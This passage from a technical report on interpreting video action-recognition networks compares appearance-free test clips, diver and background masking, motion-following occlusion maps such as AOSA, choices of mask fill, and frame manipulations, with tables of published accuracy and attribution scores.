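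The participants saw 20 labelled colour clips, then took a test without feedback on 75 colour clips and the noise and dot versions of the same clips. Half saw the noise versions first and half saw the dot versions first, and both groups found the noise versions easier. The human results may not carry over to new footage, because the participants had already seen each test clip in colour and Kumar and Giese had selected the clips to avoid very easy and very hard ones.

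The video networks began with weights from Kinetics and trained on 409 colour clips of the five actions. Kumar and Giese's own model has two pathways, one for colour frames and one for optical flow, and a "coherence gate" that weakens flow wherever neighbouring pixels move in different directions. The gate takes the flow arrows in a 9 × 9 window, scales each to length 1 and averages them:

coherence = length of the average arrow

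The arrows on a moving arm point in about the same direction, and the coherence is close to 1. Those among flickering dots largely cancel out, and the gate sets the flow to zero where coherence is below 0.30. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. Chance is 20%.

| Viewer or model | Colour | Noise (AFD5) | Dots (AFF5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 people | 98.9 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
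| Two pathways with gate | 94.8 | 68.4 | 64.3 |
| Two pathways without gate | 96.4 | 60.7 | 33.5 |
| Flow pathway only | 76.9 | 67.6 | 60.9 |
| Colour pathway only | 95.5 | 24.9 | 19.7 |
| Ilic and colleagues' two-stream network | 99.7 | 52.4 | 42.1 |
| SlowFast | 90.9 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| MViTv2 | 100.0 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| TimeSformer | 93.9 | 24.0 | 20.5 |

SlowFast scored 70.2% on AFD5 when Ilic and colleagues trained it on noise, but only 30.5% zero-shot here. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the exact gap means little, but SlowFast clearly does much better on moving noise when it has been trained on it. A low zero-shot score could mean that the network learned to rely on appearance, or that it learned to use motion but can't detect it in noise, which its early filters were never trained on.

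The flow pathway partly avoids the second problem because it converts colour clips and noise clips into similar flow images before classifying them. That probably explains most of its advantage. The gate's benefit on the dots is less surprising because Kumar and Giese designed it to suppress flickering background dots, which are what AFF5 adds, although they did not tune its settings on the altered clips.

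### Cutting out the diver or the pool

The noise clips remove all appearance at once. A more selective approach keeps the original pixels but removes either the actor or the surroundings. Broomé and colleagues did this with Diving48. They trained the same three kinds of network as on Temporal Shape, again from scratch, on unaltered clips, and then tested them on three altered versions of the test set:

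- S1 keeps the diver's outline and everything inside it, over a blurred background.
- S2 keeps a rectangular box around the diver, over a blurred background.
- T covers that box with a flat average colour and keeps the original background.

Ready-made segmentation networks often missed divers who were upside down in mid-air and picked out spectators instead. Broomé and colleagues therefore labelled 303 frames by hand and retrained a segmentation network on them. The cut-outs sometimes lack a foot or part of an arm, but in the 100 clips the researchers inspected, enough of the diver remained to follow the dive.

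Broomé and colleagues compared four-layer networks that had all reached the same accuracy on unaltered clips, as well as the best 3D convolutional network and ConvLSTM they could train. They report the fraction of its original accuracy that each network keeps, converted below to accuracy in percent. Guessing among the 48 classes gives 2.1%.

| Network | Unaltered | S1: diver cut out | S2: diver's box kept | T: diver's box masked |
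|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D convolutional, four layers | 30.0 | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| ConvLSTM, four layers | 30.0 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| TimeSformer, four layers | 30.0 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 3D convolutional, best | 50.1 | 11.7 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| ConvLSTM, best | 50.1 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 6.8 |

In the last column, where the diver is hidden, accuracy should fall to 2.1%. Every network stayed at more than three times that level, and the four-layer TimeSformer did better with the diver hidden than with only the diver visible. Broomé and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks had learned something from the background, which is plausible because the same competition venues can appear in both training and test clips.

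The networks could also have used motion that the masking left visible. The masked box moves and changes size with the diver, so it still shows the diver's path. The camera usually follows the dive too, and its movement remains visible in the unmasked background. The accuracy of 7% to 10% on T is therefore only an upper limit on what the networks got from background appearance.

The low scores on S1 and S2 are just as ambiguous. The clips keep all or nearly all of the diver's movement, yet the networks lost about three quarters of their accuracy. They may have relied on the sharp background, or the blurred scenes may have been unfamiliar. Training a second copy of each network on S1 clips would help separate these explanations, because the blur would then be familiar.

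The comparison between architectures depends on their size. When Broomé and colleagues gave the networks about 14 million parameters each, the 3D convolutional network kept more of its accuracy on S1 and S2 than the ConvLSTM did, although the ConvLSTM still fell further on T. They also examined the four-layer networks' errors on 20 clips with the diver visible. The ConvLSTM's wrong answers got 57% of the four attributes that define a dive right, compared with 44% for the 3D convolutional network and 33% for the TimeSformer. Twenty clips are too few for a firm conclusion, but the method is useful because an error that gets the somersaults right and the twist wrong suggests the network followed the movement.

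### Restyled and shuffled pairs

Accuracy on altered clips gives one number for a whole network. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* instead examines a network's units, the individual features that each layer computes, by comparing each unit's response to two versions of the same video. In one kind of pair, both versions have the same motion but are redrawn in different artistic styles, which changes their colours and textures. In the other kind, both versions have the same style and the same frames, but the frames are shuffled in one of them.

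Averaging a unit's output over space and time gives one number per clip. If that number correlates strongly across many restyled pairs, the unit responds to something that restyling preserves. If it correlates strongly across shuffled pairs, the unit responds to something in the individual frames. These two correlations, with 0.5 as the threshold for a strong one, sort units into four groups. The last column gives an interpretation of each group in terms of the cues in this report.

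| Restyled pairs | Shuffled pairs | Group | A unit that would behave this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | Static | Detects a colour or texture |
| Strong | Weak | Dynamic | Detects motion in a given direction |
| Strong | Strong | Joint | Detects an outline, or mixes motion and appearance |
| Weak | Weak | Residual | Detects neither |

Restyling largely preserves outlines, which is a problem for this method. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, an extended version of the same work, acknowledge that shape confounds the two factors, since an object's motion also reveals its boundary. A large group of joint units may therefore indicate shape detectors rather than units that combine motion with appearance.

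In both 3D convolutional networks and transformers trained on Kinetics-400, nearly all units in the final layer were static or joint. The exceptions were the Fast branch of SlowFast and a network made of that branch alone, both of which had many dynamic units. Connections from the Fast branch also raised the share of dynamic units in the Slow branch by 3.3 percentage points.

That share comes from a second measure, which summarises a whole layer. If S is the average correlation for one kind of pair, then:

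static share = exp(S_static) / [exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(1)]

The numerator of the dynamic share is exp(S_dynamic). The term exp(1) stands for pairs of identical clips, whose correlation is 1. For correlations between 0 and 1, the shares can only range from about 16% to 42%, and they are easy to misread as fractions of units. The Slow branch, trained alone on Kinetics-400, had a static share of 38.4% and a dynamic share of 21.4%. These correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.37, a wider gap than the one between the shares.

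The measure also served to compare datasets. In the first version of the work, the Slow branch had a dynamic share of 28.2% when trained on Something-Something V2 and 23.1% when trained on Diving48, the latter close to its share on Kinetics. The extended version gives 23.6% for Something-Something V2, so most of that dataset's lead disappears. For the Fast branch, the lead shrinks from 7.8 points to 4.7.

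A simpler experiment supports the same ranking. The researchers trained and tested both branches on shuffled frames, which preserve only single-frame information and unordered change. Accuracy held up well on Kinetics and Diving48 but fell further on Something-Something V2. A network can therefore do fairly well on Diving48 with little use of frame order, despite the dataset's reputation. This makes the background explanation for Broomé and colleagues' results more credible.

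Unit counts describe what a layer encodes but do not measure what the class score depends on, since a network can have many dynamic units that its final layer barely weights. Kowal and colleagues showed that switching off static units at intervals during training made networks encode more dynamic information and could improve accuracy on datasets that require it.

### Classifying from tracked points

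Two studies from 2026 remove more of the pixel information and measure how well classifiers perform with what remains. *TrAction* (Meier, Müller and colleagues, 2026) classifies actions from the paths of up to 2,500 points. A tracking network follows the points, which are chosen at random places and times in the clip. For every frame, the classifier receives each point's position, estimated depth and visibility, but no colours or textures. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of two networks that take pixels as input. For EPIC-Kitchens-100, the task is to name only the verb.

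| Input | Something-Something V2 | EPIC-Kitchens-100 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point paths (TrAction) | 45.2 | 54.1 | 33.1 |
| Middle frame only (DINOv2) | 30.8 | 44.1 | 66.5 |
| 16 frames (V-JEPA 2) | 66.7 | 67.2 | 73.0 |

On Kinetics-400, a single frame scores twice as high as all the point paths together, but on Something-Something V2 the paths score higher than the frame. This fits the single-frame results of Patrick and colleagues on the same two datasets. The paths also did better than an optical-flow network on Something-Something V2, where that network scored 38.4%, and about as well as it did on EPIC-Kitchens-100.

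Points reveal less about appearance than flow does, because a few hundred scattered points show an outline only roughly. Meier and colleagues tested this by trying to identify the person in a clip from their model's features. Accuracy was 27.3%, where chance is 20%, compared with 99.0% for DINOv2. Their model's features identified the action 76.6% of the time. On pairs of actions that mirror each other in time, such as opening and closing, the model scored 86.2%, slightly above video networks that use every pixel.

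The input contains more than trajectories, though. In a version without pre-training, accuracy on Something-Something V2 fell from 40.9% to 31.4% when Meier and colleagues removed depth, and to 32.0% when they made every path start at the same point. Some of the accuracy thus comes from where things are in the scene, and a network estimates the depth values from the pixels. Background points also record camera movement, and classes involving it were among the model's best.

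Adding the paths to V-JEPA 2 raised its accuracy by 1.6 points on Something-Something V2 and by 1.1 on EPIC-Kitchens-100. Meier and colleagues read this as a sign that networks trained on pixels miss part of the motion. But the gains are small compared with the 26.0 points that the paths added to a single frame, so V-JEPA 2 appears to have already captured most of the information in the paths.

### Silhouettes of basketball players

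*Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* studies what happens when a network can use either motion or an easier cue. Its dataset, BALLER120, contains 4,583 clips of 120 professional basketball players taking free throws. Because the action is always the same, a network has to identify each player by his looks or by how he shoots. Each clip comes in three versions with the background removed: the player in full colour, his silhouette, and a skeleton of body joints. The researchers scaled every player to the same size, so that height would not reveal identity, and removed the ball after its release.

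Three pre-trained video networks learned to identify the players accurately from full-colour clips, and versions trained on silhouettes or skeletons were competitive. When the researchers split the clips so that a player's appearance changed between training and testing, the full-colour networks got much worse, while those trained on silhouettes and skeletons held up better. The colour clips contained the same movement, so the full-colour networks could have used it, but they had relied on appearance instead. Saliency maps supported this conclusion, highlighting faces and jerseys for the full-colour networks and feet and elbows for the silhouette networks.

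The maps are the weaker evidence, since a highlighted elbow may matter for its position in one frame rather than for its movement. Silhouettes also keep the body's outline and posture, which are visible in a single frame. The test with changed appearance shows that full-colour networks depended on appearance, but not that silhouette networks depended on motion.

The cue a network relies on also depends on the task. When the same networks classified full-colour footage of free throws and three-point shots, the maps shifted to the parts of the body involved in the shot. Jerseys and faces do not help with that task, so a finding about which cue an architecture relies on applies only to the labels used in training.

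### What a motion-only score can support

An experimenter who has altered real clips should run two tests: the original classifier on the altered clips, and a copy trained on them.

| Original classifier | Retrained copy | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The original can use the information that remains |
| Near chance | Accurate | The architecture can learn it, but the original did not learn it or fails to recognise it in altered clips |
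| Near chance | Near chance | The alteration destroyed the information, or the architecture cannot use it |

A small test with human viewers helps with the last row. If people can name the actions, the information is still there.

Even the first row shows only that a classifier can use motion, not that it does so when appearance is present. For example, Kumar and Giese's two-pathway model scored 68.4% on moving noise without any training on noise, so it can use motion. But on colour clips it scored 94.8%, while the version with no flow pathway scored 95.5%. The flow pathway made the noise clips recognisable but did not measurably improve accuracy when appearance was available. To find out which cue a classifier uses on an ordinary clip, the experimenter has to remove one cue from that clip and leave the others in place.

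## Masking an object along its path and choosing what fills the gap

To hide a moving object, a mask has to move with it. The simplest way to extend Zeiler and Fergus's grey square to video is to keep the square in one place for several frames. This fixed block covers a moving object only in the frames where the object passes through that place.

In the disc clip, a 16-pixel square fixed at the top of the disc's circular path covers 79% of the 20-pixel disc in frame 1, about 25% in frames 2 and 16, and none of it in the other 13 frames. The checkerboard is fully visible in those 13 frames, so the score of a classifier that relies on it may hardly change. A square that stays centred on the disc covers 79% of it in every frame.

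The content of the mask matters as much as its movement, because a visible patch that follows an object hides the object's appearance but still shows its path.

### Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis

Uchiyama and colleagues developed adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis (AOSA) to make masks follow objects. Nobody has to mark the objects first, because AOSA starts a mask at every point of a grid and uses optical flow to move each one:

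1. Place anchor points on the first frame, one every s pixels in each direction.
2. Centre a rectangle of h × w pixels on each anchor.
3. Move each anchor by the optical flow at its position and centre a new rectangle there. Repeat this to the last frame. If an anchor leaves the picture, its mask ends at that frame.
4. Join each mask to the K other masks that move most like it.
5. Run the classifier once for each joined mask and record the class score.
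6. Combine the scores into an attribution map.

Step 4 compares movements by cosine similarity. For each mask, a vector u lists the horizontal and vertical displacements between neighbouring frames, which makes 2(T − 1) numbers for a clip of T frames. For masks i and j:

similarity = (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| × |u_j|)

Over three frames, a mask that moves 3 pixels to the right each time has u = (3, 0, 3, 0), and one that moves 6 pixels to the right has u = (6, 0, 6, 0). Their similarity is 36 / (√18 × √72) = 1. A mask that moves 3 pixels down each time has a similarity of 0 to both.

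The formula compares directions of motion and ignores speed and position. It usually joins squares on the same moving body, but it can join squares on two runners at opposite ends of a pitch. When the camera pans, it can join squares anywhere in the background. If an anchor doesn't move, the formula divides by zero, so on a still background small errors in the flow determine which masks go together.

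Uchiyama and colleagues set K to 3, so a joined mask has up to four squares. Joining helped a little. The difference between insertion and deletion AUC rose from 0.488 to 0.507 for R(2+1)D on UCF101, but by only 0.001 for both networks on Kinetics-700.

A 112 × 112-pixel frame with anchors spaced 8 pixels apart has 14 × 14 = 196 anchors. A 16-pixel square hides 256 of the frame's 12,544 pixels, or about 2%. Four squares hide up to about 8%, or less if they overlap. In the Kinetics tests, each square covered a smaller share of the frame.

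| Dataset and network | Frames | Frame width | Spacing | Square width | Share of a frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, R3D and R(2+1)D | 16 | 112 | 8 | 16 | 2.0% |
| Kinetics-700, R3D and R(2+1)D | 16 | 112 | 4 | 8 | 0.5% |
| Kinetics-400, SlowFast | 32 | 256 | 10 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Kinetics-400, TimeSformer | 8 | 224 | 8 | 16 | 0.5% |

The map in step 6 is a sum of the N masks, weighted by the scores:

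map = (1/N) × [f(clip with mask 1) × mask 1 + … + f(clip with mask N) × mask N]

A mask is 1 where the clip stays visible and 0 where it is hidden, so each pixel's total is the sum of the scores of the clips in which it was visible. If the pixel is important, the clips in which it was hidden have low scores, so leaving them out takes little away from its total, which stays high.

Taken literally, this formula favors pixels that no mask ever hid. Suppose 196 single masks give an average score of 0.85. A pixel hidden by four masks gets a value of 0.845 if each of those masks gave a score of 0.25, and 0.833 if each gave 0.85. A pixel that no mask hid gets 0.850, the highest value. Such pixels can appear when the camera pans and the anchors drift out of one side of the picture. It is safer to average the drop, f(x) − f(x with the mask), over the masks that hid each pixel, and to leave pixels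 blank if no mask reached them.

### AOSA against fixed blocks and other maps

Uchiyama and colleagues compared AOSA with four other kinds of map: fixed blocks, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and STEP. The fixed blocks lasted half the clip and covered 2% of the picture. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer by their gradients. In R3D, these maps have only 4 × 4 positions and one time step, so they cannot show change over time. STEP finds important regions by optimisation. Each cell below gives the deletion AUC (lower is better) and then the insertion AUC (higher is better).

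| Method | UCF101, R3D | UCF101, R(2+1)D | Kinetics-700, R3D | Kinetics-700, R(2+1)D | Kinetics-400, SlowFast | Kinetics-400, TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOSA | 0.158 / 0.646 | 0.182 / 0.688 | 0.045 / 0.326 | 0.057 / 0.369 | 0.121 / 0.197 | 0.150 / 0.218 |
| Fixed blocks | 0.160 / 0.585 | 0.225 / 0.644 | 0.048 / 0.310 | 0.076 / 0.378 | 0.167 / 0.214 | 0.260 / 0.263 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.206 / 0.632 | 0.245 / 0.674 | 0.088 / 0.305 | 0.119 / 0.353 | 0.146 / 0.186 | 0.162 / 0.233 |
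| SmoothGrad | 0.058 / 0.357 | 0.056 / 0.275 | 0.019 / 0.141 | 0.020 / 0.112 | 0.041 / 0.101 | 0.109 / 0.184 |
| STEP | 0.146 / 0.560 | 0.150 / 0.607 | 0.058 / 0.275 | 0.065 / 0.324 | 0.237 / 0.256 | 0.237 / 0.256 |

AOSA has the largest difference between insertion and deletion in every column except the last, where SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM are slightly ahead. It beats fixed blocks on deletion in all six columns, but fixed blocks have the better insertion score in three of them. SmoothGrad always has the lowest deletion score, and STEP's deletion scores on UCF101 are also lower than AOSA's. STEP's scores on Kinetics-400 are identical for two very different networks, which looks like a copying error.

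AOSA's advantage is clearer on a pointing test, which checks whether the brightest spot in each frame's map lies within 7 pixels of a hand-drawn box around the person. On a subset of UCF101 with such boxes, AOSA scored 0.682 with R3D and 0.747 with R(2+1)D. Fixed blocks scored 0.522 and 0.597, and STEP scored 0.672 and 0.667.

The size of that advantage depends on the experiment. *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, an earlier version of the work by Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, reported pointing scores of 0.733 for AOSA and 0.659 for fixed blocks with R3D, a lead of 7 points compared with 16 in the later version. The test also assumes that the classifier relies on the person, so a faithful map will score badly if the classifier relies on the pitch instead.

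AOSA is fairly fast. On R3D, it took 0.73 seconds per clip with 196 masks and 2.55 seconds with 784. Grad-CAM took 0.02 seconds, SmoothGrad 2.26, fixed blocks 4.76 and STEP 18.71. Fixed blocks are slow because they have to be moved through time as well as across the frame. In the earlier version of the paper, the blocks measured 16 × 16 pixels by 8 frames and moved in steps of 8 pixels and 2 frames, giving 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 positions if every block fits inside the clip. Neither version states whether AOSA's times include estimating the flow.

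An independent comparison by Gaya-Morey and colleagues was less favourable to AOSA. They tested it against their own version of fixed blocks on 30 clips from each of three datasets, using three networks. The table shows the average results. "Average drop" is the loss of confidence when only the less important parts of a clip are blurred.

| Measure | Fixed blocks | AOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion AUC (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.40 |
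| Insertion AUC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 35.0% | 26.1% |
| Pointing (higher is better) | 40.0% | 26.7% |

The comparison somewhat favours the fixed blocks on deletion and insertion, because both measures used blur as the fill, as did the fixed blocks. The pointing result was 36 hits against 24, from only 30 clips run through three networks. Both methods did much worse than a video version of LIME, which blurs a random selection of about half of some 200 regions at once, repeats this 1,000 times, and fits a linear model to the scores. Its deletion AUC averaged 0.17 and its insertion AUC 0.78. Hiding many regions at once probably helps because a classifier can often make up for the loss of any single one.

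Gaya-Morey and colleagues also identify clips on which flow-following masks fail. A cut breaks the flow, rapid camera movement makes it unreliable, and a person who enters after the first frame has no anchor of their own. Restarting the grid after each cut would help with the first problem, and starting the anchors in a middle frame and tracking them in both directions would reduce the last. An AOSA mask also normally lasts the whole clip, so it gives every moment along its path the same importance. Fixed blocks are better at showing when something matters.

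### A first-order approximation

Running a network hundreds of times per clip is expensive, so Uchiyama and colleagues also derived an approximation that avoids most of the runs. In their notation, the occluded clip g combines the original clip x with the fill v:

g = m × x + (1 − m) × v

The clip g differs from x only at the hidden pixels, by v − x. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the classifier as linear around the original clip:

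f(g) ≈ f(x) + sum over all pixels p of J_p × (g_p − x_p)

J_p is the slope of the class score with respect to pixel p. Subtracting both sides from f(x) gives the drop:

f(x) − f(g) ≈ sum over hidden pixels p of J_p × (x_p − v_p)

One forward run gives f(x), and one backward run gives every slope. The drop for any mask is then a sum over its pixels. If the fill is random, its mean μ can replace v, because the formula is linear and its average depends only on the mean. Under this approximation, drawing more samples has no effect, and a varied random fill gives the same result as a flat fill with the same mean.

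The approximation cut the time for 196 masks from 0.73 to 0.30 seconds. It lowered the difference between insertion and deletion on UCF101 and Kinetics-700 (from 0.489 to 0.428 for R3D on UCF101), but raised it slightly for SlowFast and TimeSformer. It also raised the pointing score for R3D from 0.682 to 0.763.

Uchiyama and colleagues also changed the formula to keep only the pixel contributions that lower the score, and these results depend on that change. With neither this change nor the fill sampled from the surroundings, the pointing score for R3D was only 0.489. The change makes maps cleaner, but they no longer estimate how much the score drops when pixels are hidden. If one pixel contributes +3 and its neighbour −3, hiding both changes the score by 0 to first order, while the modified formula gives 3. Such a map can show where to look, but an experimenter who needs the size of the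 drop should keep contributions of both signs. The sign in the printed formula also contradicts the surrounding text, so code should follow the text.

The approximation is least reliable when a mask has a large effect. In the earlier example with logits of 8, 2 and 2, suppose a mask lowers the top logit by 6. The top class's probability falls from 0.995 to 0.333, a drop of 0.66. But its initial slope with respect to the logit is only 0.995 × 0.005, or about 0.005, so the approximation predicts a drop of about 0.03. Using logits avoids this error, although a deep network's logits are not linear in the input pixels either.

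Motion creates a further problem because the approximation adds up the effects of separate frames. Suppose a classifier can recover the disc's direction from any few of the 16 frames. Hiding the disc in one frame then has almost no effect, and the slopes in each frame may be close to zero. The approximation would then add 16 small numbers and predict that hiding the disc in every frame causes a small drop, when the real drop would be large.

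The earlier version, by Uchiyama and colleagues, includes a partial correction. It identifies masks whose estimated drops are outliers, meaning they lie more than 1.5 times the interquartile range outside the middle half of the values. It then recalculates the slopes on a clip occluded by the most extreme mask and uses those slopes for the outliers. A simpler safeguard is to run the classifier with about 20 of the masks applied, including those with the largest estimates, and compare the real drops with the estimated ones.

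### Choosing a fill

A fill should remove the information under the mask without adding anything that could affect the score, but no fill does both perfectly. The table compares fills for a 16-frame clip with 196 masks.

| Fill | What it leaves under the mask | Distribution shift | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Nothing | Often large, with hard edges | 196 runs |
| Grey or the dataset's mean colour | Nothing | Usually smaller, but the edges remain | 196 runs |
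| Blur | Colours and coarse outlines | Small for small masks | One blurred copy and 196 runs |
| Pixels sampled from the surroundings | Nearby colours, sometimes the object's own | Small if the surroundings are uniform | 196 runs per sample |
| Inpainting | An invented background | Smallest if it succeeds | 3,136 frames to inpaint and 196 runs |

**Black and grey.** Filling with a constant colour takes the least computation and removes everything under the mask. AOSA's basic version multiplies the clip by the mask, which sets hidden pixels to zero. Zero is black in a raw clip but the dataset's mean colour if preprocessing has already subtracted the mean, so an experimenter should check which applies.

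Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that covering any region with black disturbed their networks so much that the networks failed to identify the class. Tomotaki-Dawoud, Hilsmann and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preservation over Processing*, also warn that black and grey cause distribution shift. They chose the dataset's mean colour as a way to reduce the shift with little computation, but did not compare fills.

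Their results suggest that the mean colour can also be disruptive. They tested networks that locate the joints of a cow in the last of 20 frames. One network, which treats the frames as extra colour channels of a single image, scored 0.953 on full clips, where 1 is perfect. It still scored 0.809 when the other 19 frames were shuffled, and 0.943 when the middle 60% of frames were heavily pixelated. But when those 19 frames were filled with the mean colour, it scored 0. The last frame was intact, so the flat frames probably caused much of the failure. On surgical clips, the same test lowered the score only from 0.852 to 0.743, so the effect of a fill has to be measured for each network and dataset.

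Blurring a region keeps roughly its original colours, and blurring the mask's edges too avoids a sharp boundary. Gaya-Morey and colleagues chose blur for both reasons, noting that hard edges can create new shapes. Blur erases fine texture, but it leaves a large object's colour and much of its outline. A small drop in the classifier's score could therefore mean either that the classifier does not rely on the object or that it still recognises the blurred version.

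Blur can also cause a large distribution shift when it covers much of the picture. Ilic, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Selective, Interpretable and Motion Consistent Privacy Attribute Obfuscation for Action Recognition*, blurred entire clips from three datasets and tested 13 networks without retraining them. Even the weaker of two blurs lowered average accuracy by 12 to 46 percentage points. Some of that loss comes from missing detail rather than from unfamiliar images, and accuracy alone cannot separate the two effects.

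Uchiyama and colleagues offer an option called conditional sampling, which fills the mask with random pixels modeled on its surroundings. It calculates the mean and covariance of mask-sized patches around an anchor, draws random fills from a normal distribution with those values, and averages the resulting class scores. With ten draws per mask, 196 masks need 1,960 runs, or about 7 seconds at AOSA's speed on R3D.

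This fill works well for a small object on an even background. It works less well for an object larger than the mask, because every patch must include the anchor pixel. If the anchor is in the middle of a red shirt, the patches are mostly red shirt, and so is the fill. Drawing a new fill for each frame also adds flicker, which is a form of motion. Using one draw for the whole clip avoids the flicker.

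An inpainting network replaces the hidden region with a plausible continuation of its surroundings. Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues note that this reduces distribution shift but adds substantial computation. Inpainting can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. The network might draw another ball in front of a kicking foot, or make the background shimmer if it works frame by frame.

The amount of computation matters less when the experimenter is testing a single known object, because one mask needs only 16 inpainted frames. It is sensible to search the whole clip with a fill that takes little computation, then test the object found with one that takes more.

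The shift grows with the area covered, whichever fill is used. Gaya-Morey and colleagues tested two methods that used the same blur and the same kind of regions. One hid a single region out of about 200 and had an average deletion AUC of 0.29. The other hid all but one region and averaged 0.45, a worse score, which they attribute to the clips having become too unlike normal video.

### A visible patch redraws the path

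In the first section, a grey cover over the disc lowered the score of all three classifiers. It lowered the score of the one that relied on the trajectory only because the background was the same grey. A black cover would hide the disc's outline and checkerboard, but it would appear as a black square moving clockwise around a circle, so the path would be as clear as before.

The table shows what each kind of classifier should do in the ideal case, leaving distribution shift aside.

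| Cover, present in every frame | Trajectory classifier | Shape classifier | Pixel-pattern classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black square that follows the disc and covers it | holds | falls | falls |
| Black cover with the disc's exact outline | holds | holds | falls |
| Patch of background that follows the disc | falls | falls | falls |
| Still black square over the whole circle | falls | falls | falls |

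A small drop is therefore ambiguous when the moving patch is visible. The classifier may not need the object, or it may rely on the object's path, which the patch preserves. AOSA has this problem whenever its fill stands out from the background, so its maps may understate the importance of trajectory cues. Deletion, insertion and pointing scores would not reveal this.

The outline of the mask also matters. *Can masking background and object reduce static bias for zero-shot action recognition?* (2025) fills either an object's bounding box or its exact outline with a constant colour. Filling the exact outline removes the object's texture but keeps its shape. A bounding box hides the shape better, although its width and height still change as the object turns.

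#### Evidence from moving noise

The privacy study by Ilic, Zhao and colleagues gives the closest measurement of this effect. Its aim was to hide who is in a video while keeping the action recognisable. The method covers chosen parts of the body with moving noise like that in the Appearance Free Dataset. At each pixel:

output = original + S × (noise − original)

The weight S is between 0 and 1 and is high where the picture resembles the chosen body parts. In two of the datasets, KTH and SBU, those parts were the torso, arms, legs and hair. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 13 networks for actions and 5 image networks for identity. None of these networks was trained on the altered clips. In SBU, the identity label is the pair of people in the clip.

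| Clips | KTH, action | KTH, identity | SBU, action | SBU, identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.2 | 91.9 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| Whole person filled with a mean colour | 37.5 | 35.2 | 52.6 | 30.1 |
| Moving noise on body parts | 88.7 | 5.5 | 86.7 | 13.2 |
| Guessing | 16.7 | 4.0 | 12.5 | 7.7 |

The moving noise hid identity almost completely on KTH but barely affected action recognition. The background and some of the body remained visible, so this result alone does not prove that motion made the difference. A better comparison is to cover the same body parts with fresh noise in every frame. This also hid identity, but action accuracy fell on all three datasets. It fell least on the third, which shows hand gestures, because the noise did not cover the hands. Fresh noise in every frame may also cause more distribution shift than moving noise, which would explain part of the difference.

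In the mean-colour row, covering the whole person still left action accuracy at 37.5% on KTH, well above guessing. Every action in KTH takes place in the same environments, so the background should not reveal the action. The cover's motion probably revealed some information about it. But identity accuracy was also well above guessing, so the covers must have left some appearance visible, for example in their outlines or in frames where the person detector failed.

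#### Removing the path as well

To remove both cues, the fill has to match the background behind the object. There are four practical ways to do this:

- In synthetic clips, render the clip again without the object. The saved settings make this exact.
- If the camera is still, take the median of each pixel over the whole clip. This recovers the background wherever the object covers a pixel in fewer than half the frames. The disc covers any one pixel in at most two frames out of 16.
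- If the camera moves, align the frames before taking the median, or use inpainting.
- Cover the whole area that the object passes through with one patch that does not move.

The last option takes little computation, but the patch has to be large. For the disc, it would be 80 pixels wide and hide about half of a 112-pixel frame. Its outline should also be the same for every class, because a ring-shaped patch over the disc's path would hide the disc but show that the path was a circle.

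Even a perfect background fill can leave traces of the object's motion. Removing a ball may leave its shadow on the grass, and the players will still turn to follow the ball. The experimenter should play the altered clip and check whether the path is still visible.

Running both fills on the same clip is more informative than running either alone. If the score stays about the same when a visible moving patch covers the object but falls when the background fill covers it instead, the classifier probably depends on the object's path. Before accepting that conclusion, the experimenter should check that the background fill does not also lower the score when it covers a part of the scene with no object.

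### The moving box in the Diving48 clips

The same reasoning applies to the Diving48 clips in which Broomé and colleagues covered the diver with a box in the average colour of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The box shows the diver's path, and its changing shape may also reveal part of the class. This is an inference from the box's geometry, not a measured result.

If a diver in a straight position is four times as long as they are wide, the box around them is tall when they are upright, wide after a quarter turn, and square halfway between. Over two and a half somersaults, the box changes between tall and wide ten times. A tucked diver is roughly as wide as they are tall, so their box stays close to square. The box's shape could therefore reveal the body position and, for a straight diver, the number of somersaults, but it would reveal little about twists. This information remains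 even when the camera keeps the diver in the middle of the picture.

One result suggests, though only weakly, that the ConvLSTM made little use of such information. Broomé and colleagues tested it at four stages of training. Its accuracy at recognising dives in unaltered clips rose from 30.0% to 35.0%, 38.3% and then 50.1%, but its accuracy on the covered clips, which left only the background and the box visible, stayed near 7% (7.1%, 7.0%, 7.2% and 6.8%). If the network had been learning to follow the kind of motion that the box preserves, its accuracy on the covered clips should have risen too. The evidence is weak because the network might follow a diver's movement and still fail to follow a flat box.

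Three more tests would show how much the box matters. The first is to train a small classifier on only the box's position and size, which is four numbers for each of 32 frames. Accuracy above chance, which is 2.1%, would show that the box carries class information. The second is to run the original networks on the same boxes over a plain background to see whether they can use that information, although a low score could also result from the unfamiliar scene. The third is to replace every box with a square of constant size, large enough to cover the diver in any position, which would remove the changes in shape but keep the path. If accuracy then fell, the loss of those shape changes would be the likely cause.

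## Freezing frames and learning separate masks for place and time

To remove an object's movement but keep the object in view, an experimenter has to change the sequence of frames rather than hide parts of the picture. Freezing, reversing, shuffling and dropping frames all change the sequence, but each leaves a different part of the clip intact.

### What each change removes and keeps

| Change | Keeps | Removes | Side effect |
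|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the clip at one frame | Everything visible in that frame | All movement, and anything visible only in other frames | A perfectly still clip |
| Reverse the clip | Every frame, the speed and the figure traced | The direction of time | Some impossible events, such as water flowing upwards |
| Shuffle the frames | Every frame | Order and smooth movement | Large jumps |
| Blank out some frames | The other frames, in their places | Everything at those moments | Flat frames |
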